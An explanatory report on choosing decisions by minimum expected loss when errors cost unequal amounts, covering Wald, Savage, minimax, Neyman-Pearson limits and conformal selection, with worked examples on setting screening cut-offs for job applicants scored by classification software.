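# Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss when errors cost unequal amounts, and its use in AI-assisted hiring and screening

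## How do two unequal error costs turn a probability into a decision?

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to choose an action when its result depends on a fact the chooser does not know. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage gave the theory its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. Many of its applications are decisions between two options, such as treating a patient or waiting, granting or refusing a loan, and interviewing or rejecting a job applicant. Either option can be a mistake, and the two mistakes rarely cause equal losses. Under the theory, the chooser multiplies the loss from each possible mistake by its probability and takes the action with the lower result. Wald and Savage gave different reasons for following this rule.

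Many employers now screen applications with software that returns a score or a probability, but a probability alone doesn't determine what to do with an application. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The decision also depends on how bad it is to get wet and how tiresome it is to carry an umbrella on a dry day.

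### Actions, states and costs

Consider a firm that is deciding whom to interview. For each applicant it has two actions, to accept (invite the applicant to interview) or to reject (turn the applicant down). The right choice depends on a state of the world that the firm cannot yet see, namely whether the applicant is suitable for the job. Suppose that interviewing someone unsuitable wastes $1,000 of staff time, and that missing a suitable candidate costs the firm $19,000. Estimating such figures for a real employer is hard, and here they are simply assumptions. A table with a loss for each pairing of action and state is a cost matrix:

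| | Applicant is suitable | Applicant is not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Invite to interview | $0 | $1,000 (wrong acceptance) |
| Turn down | $19,000 (wrong rejection) | $0 |

Statisticians call a wrong acceptance a false positive and a wrong rejection a false negative. In this report, "positive" means suitable. Much of the literature is medical and uses "positive" to mean having the disease, so a missed cancer corresponds to a missed candidate, and an unnecessary biopsy corresponds to a wasted interview.

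Mistakes of both kinds are unavoidable when the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their stylised figure, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats at lower pressures catches more glaucoma but also treats more healthy eyes. Reducing both errors at once requires evidence that overlaps less between the two groups.

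### From evidence to a probability

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are suitable. Before the firm looks at any applications, the probability that a given applicant is suitable is 10%. This is called the base rate. Suppose also that 45% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones have done a similar job before. How probable is it that an applicant with such experience is suitable?

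Counting gives the answer. Of the 100 suitable applicants, 45 have the experience. Of the 900 unsuitable ones, 180 do. So 225 applicants have it, and 45 of those 225 are suitable, which is 20%. This is the posterior probability, the probability once the evidence has come in. Bayes' theorem is the same count written in probabilities:

P(suitable | experience) = (0.10 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.20

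The calculation is shorter with odds. A base rate of 10% means the odds that an applicant is suitable are 1 to 9. Suitable applicants are 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25 times as likely as unsuitable ones to have the experience, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is the same 20% probability as before. For an applicant without the experience, the likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69, and the probability of suitability falls to about 7%.

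One can keep multiplying in this way as more evidence arrives, but only if each new item adds information of its own. Swets and colleagues warn that counting duplicate evidence twice artificially doubles its effect on the estimate, so a CV and an online profile that list the same previous job count as one piece of evidence.

### The cut-off

Write p for the probability that an applicant is suitable, c_FP for the cost of a wrong acceptance and c_FN for the cost of a wrong rejection. Inviting the applicant is a mistake only if the applicant is unsuitable, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected loss of inviting is (1 − p) × c_FP. Turning the applicant down is a mistake only if the applicant is suitable, so its expected loss is p × c_FN. The firm does better to invite, or at least no worse, when

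(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The quantity on the right is the cut-off. With the firm's costs, it is 1,000 / (1,000 + 19,000), or 5%. At exactly that probability, both actions have an expected loss of $950, so the firm can take either. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, derive the same formula for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

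For the applicant with the relevant experience, p is 0.20. Inviting the applicant has an expected loss of 0.80 × $1,000 = $800, and rejecting them has an expected loss of 0.20 × $19,000 = $3,800. The firm should therefore invite the applicant, even though they are four times as likely to be unsuitable as suitable. Elkan (2001) argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making is that it can be right to act as if one thing were true when something else is more probable. His example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

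A firm that invited only applicants with a probability above 0.5 would reject this one, adding $3,000 to its expected cost. For this firm, the wrong choice adds an expected $20,000 times the distance between the applicant's probability p and 0.05. Rejecting someone at 6% therefore adds $200, and rejecting someone at 49% adds $8,800.

A cut-off of 0.5 is common because it is the usual software default. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize the number of correct classifications, which amounts to using this cut-off, and scikit-learn hard-codes it into the function that returns a yes or a no. By the formula, 0.5 is right when the two errors cost the same. The scikit-learn guide calls such defaults "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example in which the best cut-off is about 0.02.

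Another option is to leave the cut-off at 0.5 and change the training data. Elkan proves how large the change must be. The firm in the example would keep only one in 19 of the unsuitable applicants in the data, so that a true probability of 5% would appear as 50%. Elkan advises against this because changing the balance of examples has little effect on the classifiers that several standard methods produce, and it is simpler to train on the original data and apply the cost-based cut-off to the resulting probabilities.

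### When correct decisions have costs too

The cost matrix above has zeros for both correct decisions, which is a simplification. An interview with a suitable applicant takes up staff time as well, and a good hire brings in money. The general formula needs all four cells. Let a and b be the losses from inviting and from turning down an unsuitable applicant, and let c and d be the losses from inviting and from turning down a suitable one. The firm should invite when (1 − p)a + pc is no greater than (1 − p)b + pd, and the cut-off becomes

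(a − b) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

When b and c are zero, this reduces to the two-cost formula. The costs affect the decision only through how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in each state, which is a − b for unsuitable applicants and d − c for suitable ones.

Elkan observes that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves the cut-off unchanged, so the firm can count costs in dollars or in hours of staff time, and only the ratio of 19 to 1 matters. Adding the same amount to every entry also changes nothing. Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require each wrong action to cost more than the corresponding right one. If either condition failed, the firm would have no reason to look at the applications. For example, if interviews were free, so that a equalled b, the cut-off would be zero and the firm should invite everyone. If the post were already filled and a missed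 candidate cost nothing, it should invite no one.

The entries can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it reaches about 23%. An employer that loses more by missing a good engineer than by missing a good clerk likewise needs a separate cut-off for each job.

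Elkan's other warning is about baselines. He criticises a much-used dataset of German loan applicants whose published cost matrix charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whoever the applicant was, he argues, so the two entries for refusal must be equal. The 1 is forgone profit, measured against making the loan, while the 5 is money lost, measured against the cash the bank started with. A bank that has each of the four possible outcomes once gains 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 down, while a bank that lends to four customers who repay ends up 4 up. The difference is 8, but the published matrix gives 6.

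The firm's cost matrix has the same flaw. Measured from the firm's position before it decides, rejecting any applicant costs nothing, inviting an unsuitable one costs $1,000, and inviting a suitable one gains $19,000. The cut-off is still 1,000 / (1,000 + 19,000), or 5%, because the correction shifts both entries for suitable applicants by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Correcting the German matrix doesn't change its cut-off either, and the bank should still lend when the probability of repayment is at least five in six. The flaw that Elkan found therefore distorts totals, and in particular comparisons between groups with different numbers of good applicants, but it doesn't change the cut-off.

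Counting the same opportunity twice does change the cut-off. Suppose the firm credits itself with $19,000 for inviting a suitable applicant and also charges itself $19,000 for turning one down. Its cut-off then drops to 1,000 / 39,000, or about 2.6%. Elkan prefers to record outcomes as benefits, all measured from the position before the decision, because this makes such mistakes harder to make.

### The same rule applied to the evidence

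Sometimes it is easier to ask how strong the evidence must be than how high the probability must be. Since the posterior odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, the firm should invite an applicant when

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (c_FP / c_FN).

Swets and colleagues give a four-cell version of this and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. At a base rate of 10%, the firm's threshold is 9 × 1/19, or about 0.47. The firm should therefore turn someone down only on evidence that is less than half as probable in a suitable applicant as in an unsuitable one, so applicants need not show any evidence of suitability.

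The evidence needed to justify an interview also depends on the base rate. Suppose the firm advertises more widely and only 2% of the new applicants are suitable. The likelihood-ratio threshold becomes 49 × 1/19, or about 2.6, so previous experience, with its likelihood ratio of 2.25, is no longer enough. The same CV that meant a 20% chance of suitability now means about 4.4%. The cut-off on the probability is still 5%, because it depends only on the costs. This makes a model's raw score easy to misread, since a score that justified an interview in one pool of applicants may not justify one in another.

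### Reading the costs back from a cut-off

The formula can also be used to work out the cost ratio that a cut-off implies. Anyone who acts at a cut-off of t in effect treats a wrong rejection as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrong acceptance. This is useful because people can often say at what risk they would act, even when they would struggle to say how bad it would be to miss a cancer or lose a candidate.

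Medicine had taken up the idea by 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the analysis's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while the diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer used utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit B as what treatment adds for a patient who has the disease, and the harm H as what it takes from a patient who does not. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). This is the same cut-off as in the four-cell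 calculation, written in different notation. If B is $19,000 and H is $1,000, the cut-off is 5%.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient with suspected deep venous thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein. He estimates that blood-thinning treatment cuts the risk of death from 10% to 2% in patients who have a clot, and exposes those who do not to a 1% risk of fatal bleeding. The benefit is eight times the harm, so the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above one in nine, about 11%. Habbema then supposes that the doctor is confident only that the ratio lies between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1, which puts the cut-off between one in sixteen and one in six. The doctor can still withhold treatment below that range and treat above it, so the uncertainty about the ratio matters only for patients within it. An employer can reason in the same way. If a missed candidate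 costs between $9,000 and $39,000, the cut-off is between 10% and 2.5%, and an applicant at 20% gets an interview wherever the cost falls in that range.

A cut-off also implies a ratio between the two error costs. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's cut-off is therefore 10%, which means he or she regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Official cut-offs can be read the same way. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, bases its recommendations for urgent cancer referral on a 3% risk that the patient's symptoms come from cancer. Few recommendations in its previous guideline went below 5%. By the formula, moving from 5% to 3% raises the weight on a missed cancer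 from about 19 times that of a needless referral to about 32 times.

Someone would have to believe that ratio for the cut-off to be right, but they don't always believe it. NICE weighed financial and clinical costs together and published no ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds from Pauker and Kassirer's model have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They suggest several reasons, including that people do not maximise expected utility and that analysts sometimes count the same harm in both the probability and the utility. Still, working back from a cut-off to the ratio it implies is a good way to expose a cut-off that nobody chose. An employer who leaves the software at 0.5 is acting as if losing a suitable candidate were no worse than wasting one interview, and few employers would say they believe that if asked.

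### What happens when the costs are very unequal

As the ratio grows, the cut-off falls towards zero, until nearly every applicant is above it. In the example, applicants with previous experience have a 20% chance of being suitable and those without it have a 7% chance. Both figures exceed the 5% cut-off, so the firm should invite all 1,000 applicants.

Inviting everyone has the lowest total cost, $900,000 for 900 wasted interviews. Inviting only the 225 applicants with experience wastes 180 interviews and misses 55 suitable people, which costs $1,225,000. With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm would invite no one and lose $1.9 million, although 90% of its decisions would be correct. Experience was good evidence of suitability, but it could not change any decision because lacking it did not lower anyone's chance of being suitable below one in twenty. To be useful to this firm, a screening method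 has to identify some applicants whose chance is below that level, which is much harder than ranking the better applicants above the worse.

Vickers and colleagues find the same pattern in their prostate example, where 10% of the men have aggressive cancer. Using their prediction model is better than giving every man a biopsy across most of the cut-offs they consider. Below a cut-off of about 2 or 3%, biopsying everyone is slightly better. A model with accurate probabilities would do at least as well as that policy, so some of the men given a very low predicted risk must have a true risk above the cut-off. When the costs are this unequal, small errors in the lowest predicted risks can make using the model worse than ignoring it.

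If the costs were reversed, with a wrong acceptance costing $19,000 and a wrong rejection $1,000, the cut-off would be 95%, and a firm would invite none of these applicants.

Most recruiters will think it absurd to invite all 1,000 applicants, and they will often be right, because the calculation assumes that the thousandth interview costs the same $1,000 as the first. If a firm has room for only fifty interviews, each one it gives takes a place from another applicant, so the cost of a wasted interview includes the possible loss of a suitable applicant. This raises the cost of a wrong acceptance, and the cut-off rises with it until about fifty applicants remain above it.

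## Why minimise expected loss rather than follow another rule?

The 5% cut-off minimises average loss, but a firm could choose a different rule. It could guard against the worst case, or promise to miss no more than one suitable applicant in twenty, however many interviews that takes. Wald and Savage each gave an argument for minimising average loss instead. Wald's argument compares whole policies and doesn't require a base rate, while Savage's starts from the conditions a person's choices must meet to be consistent.

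### Wald's argument

Wald published the core of his theory in 1939 and the full version in a book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, in 1950. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that the 1939 paper already contained all the main concepts, though not always under their later names. The theory's central object is a decision rule, which fixes in advance what to do for each possible piece of evidence. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss when that state is the true one.

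Suppose the firm can see only whether an applicant has done a similar job before, as 45% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones have. If it doesn't randomise, it has four rules to choose from:

| Rule | Risk if the applicant is unsuitable | Risk if the applicant is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Invite everyone | $1,000 | $0 |
| Invite only the experienced | $200 | $10,450 |
| Invite only the inexperienced | $800 | $8,550 |
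| Invite no one | $0 | $19,000 |

Inviting only experienced applicants, for example, wastes $1,000 on each of the 20% of unsuitable applicants who have experience, an average of $200 per unsuitable applicant. It also loses $19,000 on each of the 55% of suitable applicants who lack experience, an average of $10,450 per suitable applicant. None of these figures depends on the base rate.

No rule in the table has the lowest risk in both states. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) describes Wald's procedure as discarding the inadmissible rules and then choosing among the rest by some further criterion. A rule is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Hardly anyone objects to discarding such rules, but people disagree about which further criterion to use.

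Inadmissible policies can look ordinary. Suppose the firm has two offices with the same mix of applicants, and one invites everyone while the other invites no one. Between them, they interview half of the unsuitable applicants and miss half of the suitable ones. If both offices instead invited every experienced applicant and three in eight of the inexperienced ones, chosen at random, they would still interview half of the unsuitable applicants but miss only 34% of the suitable ones. The original arrangement was therefore a mistake whatever the base rate and however serious it is to miss a suitable candidate.

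Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk for unsuitable applicants on the horizontal axis and its risk for suitable applicants on the vertical axis. The firm can reach any point on the straight line between two rules by randomising between them, so the points it can reach form a solid shape with no dents. (Lecture notes from KTH, a university in Stockholm, give a short proof.) Here the shape is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. The admissible rules lie along its lower-left boundary, which runs from "invite no one" through "invite only the experienced" to "invite everyone". On that boundary, the firm cannot lower one risk without raising the other.

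If the base rate of suitable applicants is π, a rule's average loss is (1 − π) times its risk for unsuitable applicants plus π times its risk for suitable ones. Points with equal average loss lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the line is steeper when the base rate is lower. The best rule is the last point of the shape that the line touches as it slides towards the zero corner. At a base rate of 10%, the best rule is "invite everyone", with an average loss of $900. Between about 2.3% and 7.1% it is "invite only the experienced", and below 2.3% it is "invite no one".

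Conversely, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some base rate. The shape has no dents, so every point on its lower-left boundary is the last point of contact for some line, and each line corresponds to a base rate. This result is the two-state case of Wald's complete class theorem. Robbins (1951), reviewing *Statistical decision functions*, thought the theorem would be the book's main interest for most readers.

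*Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz 1951) covers problems with finitely many states and actions, such as the firm's. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of rules that minimise expected loss. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1949), a paper with the same title as the later book, weakened several of the conditions. For discrete data, for instance, it dropped the requirement that the set of possible distributions be compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

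The theorem leaves the choice of base rate open. Even "Invite no one" is admissible, because it would be right if suitable applicants were rare enough. The theorem also can't separate beliefs from losses. A firm that thinks suitable applicants are rare and that missing one is a very large loss can follow exactly the same rule as a firm that thinks they are common and that missing one is a small loss. Robbins pointed out that there are usually so many admissible rules that the statistician has to narrow them down by other means. The theorem does exclude trading wasted interviews for missed candidates at two different rates at once, as the two offices did.

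### Deciding one case at a time

Wald's risk averages over all the evidence the firm might see, whereas the cut-off applies to the evidence it has actually seen about one applicant. Both lead to the same decisions. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 applicants are suitable. Then 210 applicants have experience, 18 of them suitable, and 790 have none, 22 of them suitable. The costs for each group are:

| | Invite the group | Turn the group down |
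|---|---|---|
| 210 with experience | $192,000 | $342,000 |
| 790 without experience | $768,000 | $418,000 |

The total cost of a rule is the sum of one figure from each row, and the choice in one row does not affect the figures in the other. Taking the smaller figure in each row therefore gives the lowest total, $610,000. The 5% cut-off leads to the same choices, because the probability of suitability is above it in the experienced group (8.6%) and below it in the other (2.8%). More detailed evidence adds rows, but the total is still a sum of figures chosen separately. The argument does not hold when choices affect one another, as when there are only fifty interview slots.

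### Savage's argument

Wald took the losses as given and did not specify the base rate. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived both a probability and a utility from a person's preferences. He proposed seven postulates about choices between acts. One is that preferences form a single ranking, so someone who prefers act f to g and g to h also prefers f to h.

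Another postulate expresses what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. In the formal version, if two acts have the same result whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared result is.

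Savage infers probabilities from choices. For example, someone about to break a brown egg and a white egg will win a dollar if the egg they name turns out to be good. If they name the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good than the white one. Given Savage's postulates, comparisons like this determine a numerical probability for every event, and choices among gambles determine a utility for every outcome. His theorem is that anyone who satisfies the postulates chooses as if to maximise expected utility. If loss is utility with its sign reversed, this is the same as minimising expected loss.

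Savage knew that people often break the postulates, and he offered them mainly as a way to "police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he could not refute someone who broke them and was happy to keep doing so. He could only describe his own reaction. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble giving up one of the three preferences.

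The theorem doesn't make anyone's probabilities accurate. A recruiter who is convinced that applicants with a spelling mistake in their CV are almost never suitable can satisfy all seven postulates and still be badly wrong. The theorem also doesn't show how to repair an inconsistency. Savage imagines someone who thinks that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, and also that four or five heads in five tosses are more likely than heads on the first two. The first belief gives these events probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, which contradicts the second. The person must give up one of the beliefs, but the theory doesn't determine which. Savage also conceded that his postulates imply he could state the probability of a Democratic president to any number of decimal places, which he could not do.

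An employer who accepts Savage's argument has a reason to weight each possible loss by its probability and choose the action with the lowest total. The argument alone doesn't justify believing a probability that software produces.

### Allais and Ellsberg

The best-known objections to Savage are examples in which sensible people break the sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais devised one of them, and Savage discusses it at length. It can be set up as a lottery with 100 tickets:

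| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather be certain of a fortune than take even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are about equal and the prize is five times as large. But within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so by the sure-thing principle those tickets should not affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3 and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4, so no utility function fits both preferences.

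Savage had these preferences himself when he first saw the example. After laying out the tickets as above, he decided that he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4 and that his first reaction had been an error. He compared it to the error of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to the price of a new car because the difference seems small, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. He also accepted that anyone who kept the original preferences after careful thought would have to give up or modify the principle.

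This reply persuades only people who change their minds on seeing the table. The others may simply value certainty. The objection matters less for the firm, because neither of its actions has a certain result. Inviting an applicant may waste $1,000, and turning one down may lose $19,000.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 objection is more relevant to hiring because it concerns unknown probabilities. In its standard form, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and people bet on the colour of one drawn ball to win a prize. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite. Again, the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, and that result is the same for both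 bets within each pair.

A follower of Savage can again reply that the yellow balls should not matter. The other response is to change the axioms. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, trace this response to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose 1989 axioms allow a person to judge each act by its worst case. In the usual version, the person holds a set of probabilities and judges each act by its expected result under the least favourable one. In a note to his second edition, Savage called it tempting to represent unsure opinions by a set of probabilities.

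In hiring, this rule can favour an applicant the firm knows less about. Suppose the firm knows that one applicant has a 4% chance of being suitable. The expected loss is $960 for inviting this applicant and $760 for turning them down, so the firm turns them down. For another applicant, it knows only that the chance is between 2% and 6%. The highest expected loss is now $980 for inviting and $1,140 for turning down, so the firm interviews this applicant, even though the middle of the range is also 4%. Some firms might accept this effect, but a firm that uses the rule should know about it.

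### Minimax

Wald suggested minimax, rather than minimising expected loss, for a statistician who had no probabilities for the states. Minimax means choosing the rule with the lowest risk in its worst state. Robbins quotes him as finding this attitude "perhaps not unreasonable", and Savage recalls that Wald gave no further motivation for it.

Suppose the firm has no evidence about an applicant and no idea of the base rate. If it invites the applicant with probability q, its expected loss is $1,000 × q if the applicant is unsuitable and $19,000 × (1 − q) if the applicant is suitable. Raising q increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.95. The firm should therefore invite at random with a probability of 95%, which makes its expected loss $950 whether or not the applicant is suitable.

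The expected loss was also $950 for an applicant exactly at the 5% cut-off. The two figures match because a minimax firm in effect assumes the base rate that is worst for it, which here is 5%. With no evidence, the lowest expected loss the firm can achieve at a base rate of π is the smaller of $1,000 × (1 − π) and $19,000 × π, and this is highest, at $950, when π is 5%. Schneeweiss gives the general result that, under suitable conditions, a minimax rule minimises expected loss for the least favourable prior, meaning the probabilities of the states that make the lowest achievable expected loss as high as possible.

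Evidence improves the guarantee, but only slightly here. If the firm can see whether applicants have experience, the minimax rule is to invite everyone who does and a randomly chosen 91% of those who don't. This lowers the guaranteed figure from $950 to about $929. The least favourable base rate is now 7.1%, which puts an inexperienced applicant exactly at the cut-off.

Minimax doesn't require a base rate, but it is expensive when the firm has even a rough idea of one. Without evidence, the minimax rule costs $950 per applicant at every base rate. Inviting everyone costs only $500 per applicant if half are suitable, and inviting no one costs only $190 if 1% are suitable. Robbins doubted that minimax would be of much use because most statisticians have at least vague feelings about which states are likely. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that the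 internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax, one should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. A person who minimises expected loss never needs to toss a coin, because a random mixture of acts can't have a lower expected loss than the best act in the mixture.

### Minimax regret

Minimax has another weakness, which doesn't show up with the firm's current cost matrix. Suppose the firm instead measures losses from Elkan's baseline, which is its position before it decides. The cut-off stays the same, but rejecting any applicant now carries no loss, so any rule that sometimes invites unsuitable applicants has a worse worst case than rejecting everyone. A minimax firm would therefore invite no one, even if its test were only slightly fallible.

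Savage made the same point about a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away loses 1 unit of utility, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who minimises the worst loss will throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound. The remedy is to measure how far each result falls short of the best possible result in the same state. This shortfall is now called regret, and choosing the rule with the smallest maximum regret is called minimax regret. In the firm's original cost matrix, the right action in each state has zero loss, so loss equals regret and minimising the worst loss is the same as minimising the worst regret.

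Manski and Tetenov credit minimax regret to Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book, where he suggested it because he found minimax too conservative. But Savage wrote that he had thought the idea of regret was Wald's until Wald disowned it. Wald's published work always stated the rule in terms of plain losses, according to Savage, but the two versions coincide in the problems Wald treated as typical, which led to the misunderstanding. In conversation, Wald was "tentatively sympathetic". Savage disliked the word "regret" and later stopped supporting either version. In the preface to his second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

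Savage did find a use for minimax regret in groups that must act together while disagreeing about the probabilities, such as juries. The group picks the act that minimises the largest expected regret of any member, calculated from that member's own probabilities. Savage thought that members might accept the result if that figure was small, but it often won't be. If one member of a hiring panel thinks that 1% of applicants are suitable and another thinks that 50% are, then without evidence the compromise is to invite each applicant with a probability of about 92%. Each member then expects to lose about $735 more per applicant than under their own preferred policy.

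Minimax regret can also help when the firm trusts its probabilities but not its costs. Suppose, as before, that a missed candidate costs between $9,000 and $39,000. For an applicant with a 4% chance of being suitable, inviting them has an expected loss of $960, and turning them down has an expected loss of between $360 and $1,560. Either choice has a maximum regret of $600. Inviting has the lower maximum regret above 4%, and turning the applicant down has the lower one below 4%. If the firm doesn't randomise, its cut-off is therefore 4%, the same as it would get by minimising expected loss with a missed candidate costing $24,000, the midpoint of the range.

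The firm therefore avoids putting probabilities on the possible costs, but its cut-off now depends on the ends of the range. If someone argues that a missed candidate could cost as much as $99,000, the midpoint rises to $54,000 and the cut-off falls to 1.8%, however far-fetched the new figure is. The statistician Herman Chernoff found another problem that arises with more than two actions. Adding an option can change the choice among the old ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Savage compared this to a shopper who hears that the butcher has geese and so buys a duck instead of a chicken. Similarly, adding a telephone interview to the options could reverse a firm's preference between inviting and rejecting a candidate.

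### Aversion to risk

All the calculations so far have treated a loss of $19,000 as 19 times as bad as a loss of $1,000. A small business might find the larger loss worse than that. Savage's theorem allows for this because it concerns expected utility, and utility need not be proportional to money. A firm that finds the larger loss 40 times as bad should use a cut-off of 1/41, or about 2.4%. Such a risk-averse firm still minimises expected loss, but it measures loss in utility rather than dollars, so it must specify how risk-averse it is.

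*Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* derives the best cut-offs for a classifier that informs a choice between two actions, and finds that risk aversion can raise or lower the cut-off, depending on the share of positive cases and the ratio of the costs. The loss from assuming the wrong attitude to risk is proportionally larger when the classifier has many false positives. For a large employer that makes thousands of such decisions, the gains and losses largely even out, so dollars are probably a good enough measure.

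Manski and Tetenov make a more radical proposal. They see no compelling reason to judge a rule only by its mean loss, and suggest looking at quantiles of the loss as well. They suspect that Wald used the mean partly because statisticians of his time habitually did. The complete class theorem still applies to decisions like the firm's despite their criticism, because they prove that when each state has only two possible losses, a rule that is admissible by its average loss is also admissible by its whole distribution of losses.

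Minimising a quantile of the loss, such as the median, instead of the expected loss changes which admissible rule is chosen, and it works badly here because it ignores how much more a missed candidate costs than a wasted interview. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of being suitable and a wasted interview costs $1,000. The median loss is zero from turning the applicant down and $1,000 from inviting them. A firm that minimised its median loss would therefore turn the applicant down, even if a missed candidate cost a million dollars. As long as a missed candidate costs more than a wasted interview, using the 90th percentile always gives a cut-off of 10% and using the 95th always gives 5%, so choosing the percentile amounts to choosing the cut-off directly.

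### Limits on error rates

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach, from around 1930, uses neither the losses from errors nor base rates. The statistician sets a limit on the rate of one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) attributes the usual 5% limit only to long-standing convention. Machine-learning researchers have adopted the approach for classifiers. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a firm that adjusts its cut-off until the error rate is exactly 5% in its data may well exceed 5% on new cases. Newer algorithms therefore leave a margin, so that the true rate stays within the limit with high probability.

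Suppose the firm decides to turn down at most 5% of suitable applicants. If experience is its only evidence, its best option is to invite everyone with experience and turn down one in eleven of the rest at random. It then interviews about 93% of the unsuitable applicants. Using data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also finds that limiting one error rate can leave the other high. It proposes allowing a third answer, "no decision", and limiting both error rates among the decided cases, but this leaves some cases unresolved.

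The Neyman-Pearson rule is on the lower-left boundary of the firm's parallelogram, so it too minimises expected loss for some combination of base rate and costs. With a base rate of 10%, this firm acts as if a missed candidate were about 13 times as bad as a wasted interview. If the base rate fell to 1% and the firm kept its 5% limit, the implied ratio would rise to 144, even though the costs of both mistakes had stayed the same. A fixed limit therefore doesn't avoid the question of costs, but it makes sense when someone else imposes it or when a firm wants to make a promise it can check.

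Armstrong and colleagues make a similar calculation for scientific experiments. The usual standards, a 5% chance of claiming an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, imply that a false claim is four times as bad as a missed effect. But if the loss grows with the size of the effect, and the researcher uses minimax regret, the same 5% standard implies a ratio of about 102. Inferring a ratio of losses from an error limit therefore requires care about what the losses are.

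Conformal selection instead limits the share of unsuitable people on the shortlist. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced the method, with job hiring as one of its main examples. The firm needs a scoring model and a set of past applicants whose suitability it knows. For each new applicant, it calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of past applicants who scored at least as high but proved unsuitable. It then ranks the new applicants from lowest p-value to highest. With 1,000 new applicants and a limit of 20%, it shortlists the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.2 × k / 1,000. Averaged over many such shortlists, the share of unsuitable people will be at most 20%.

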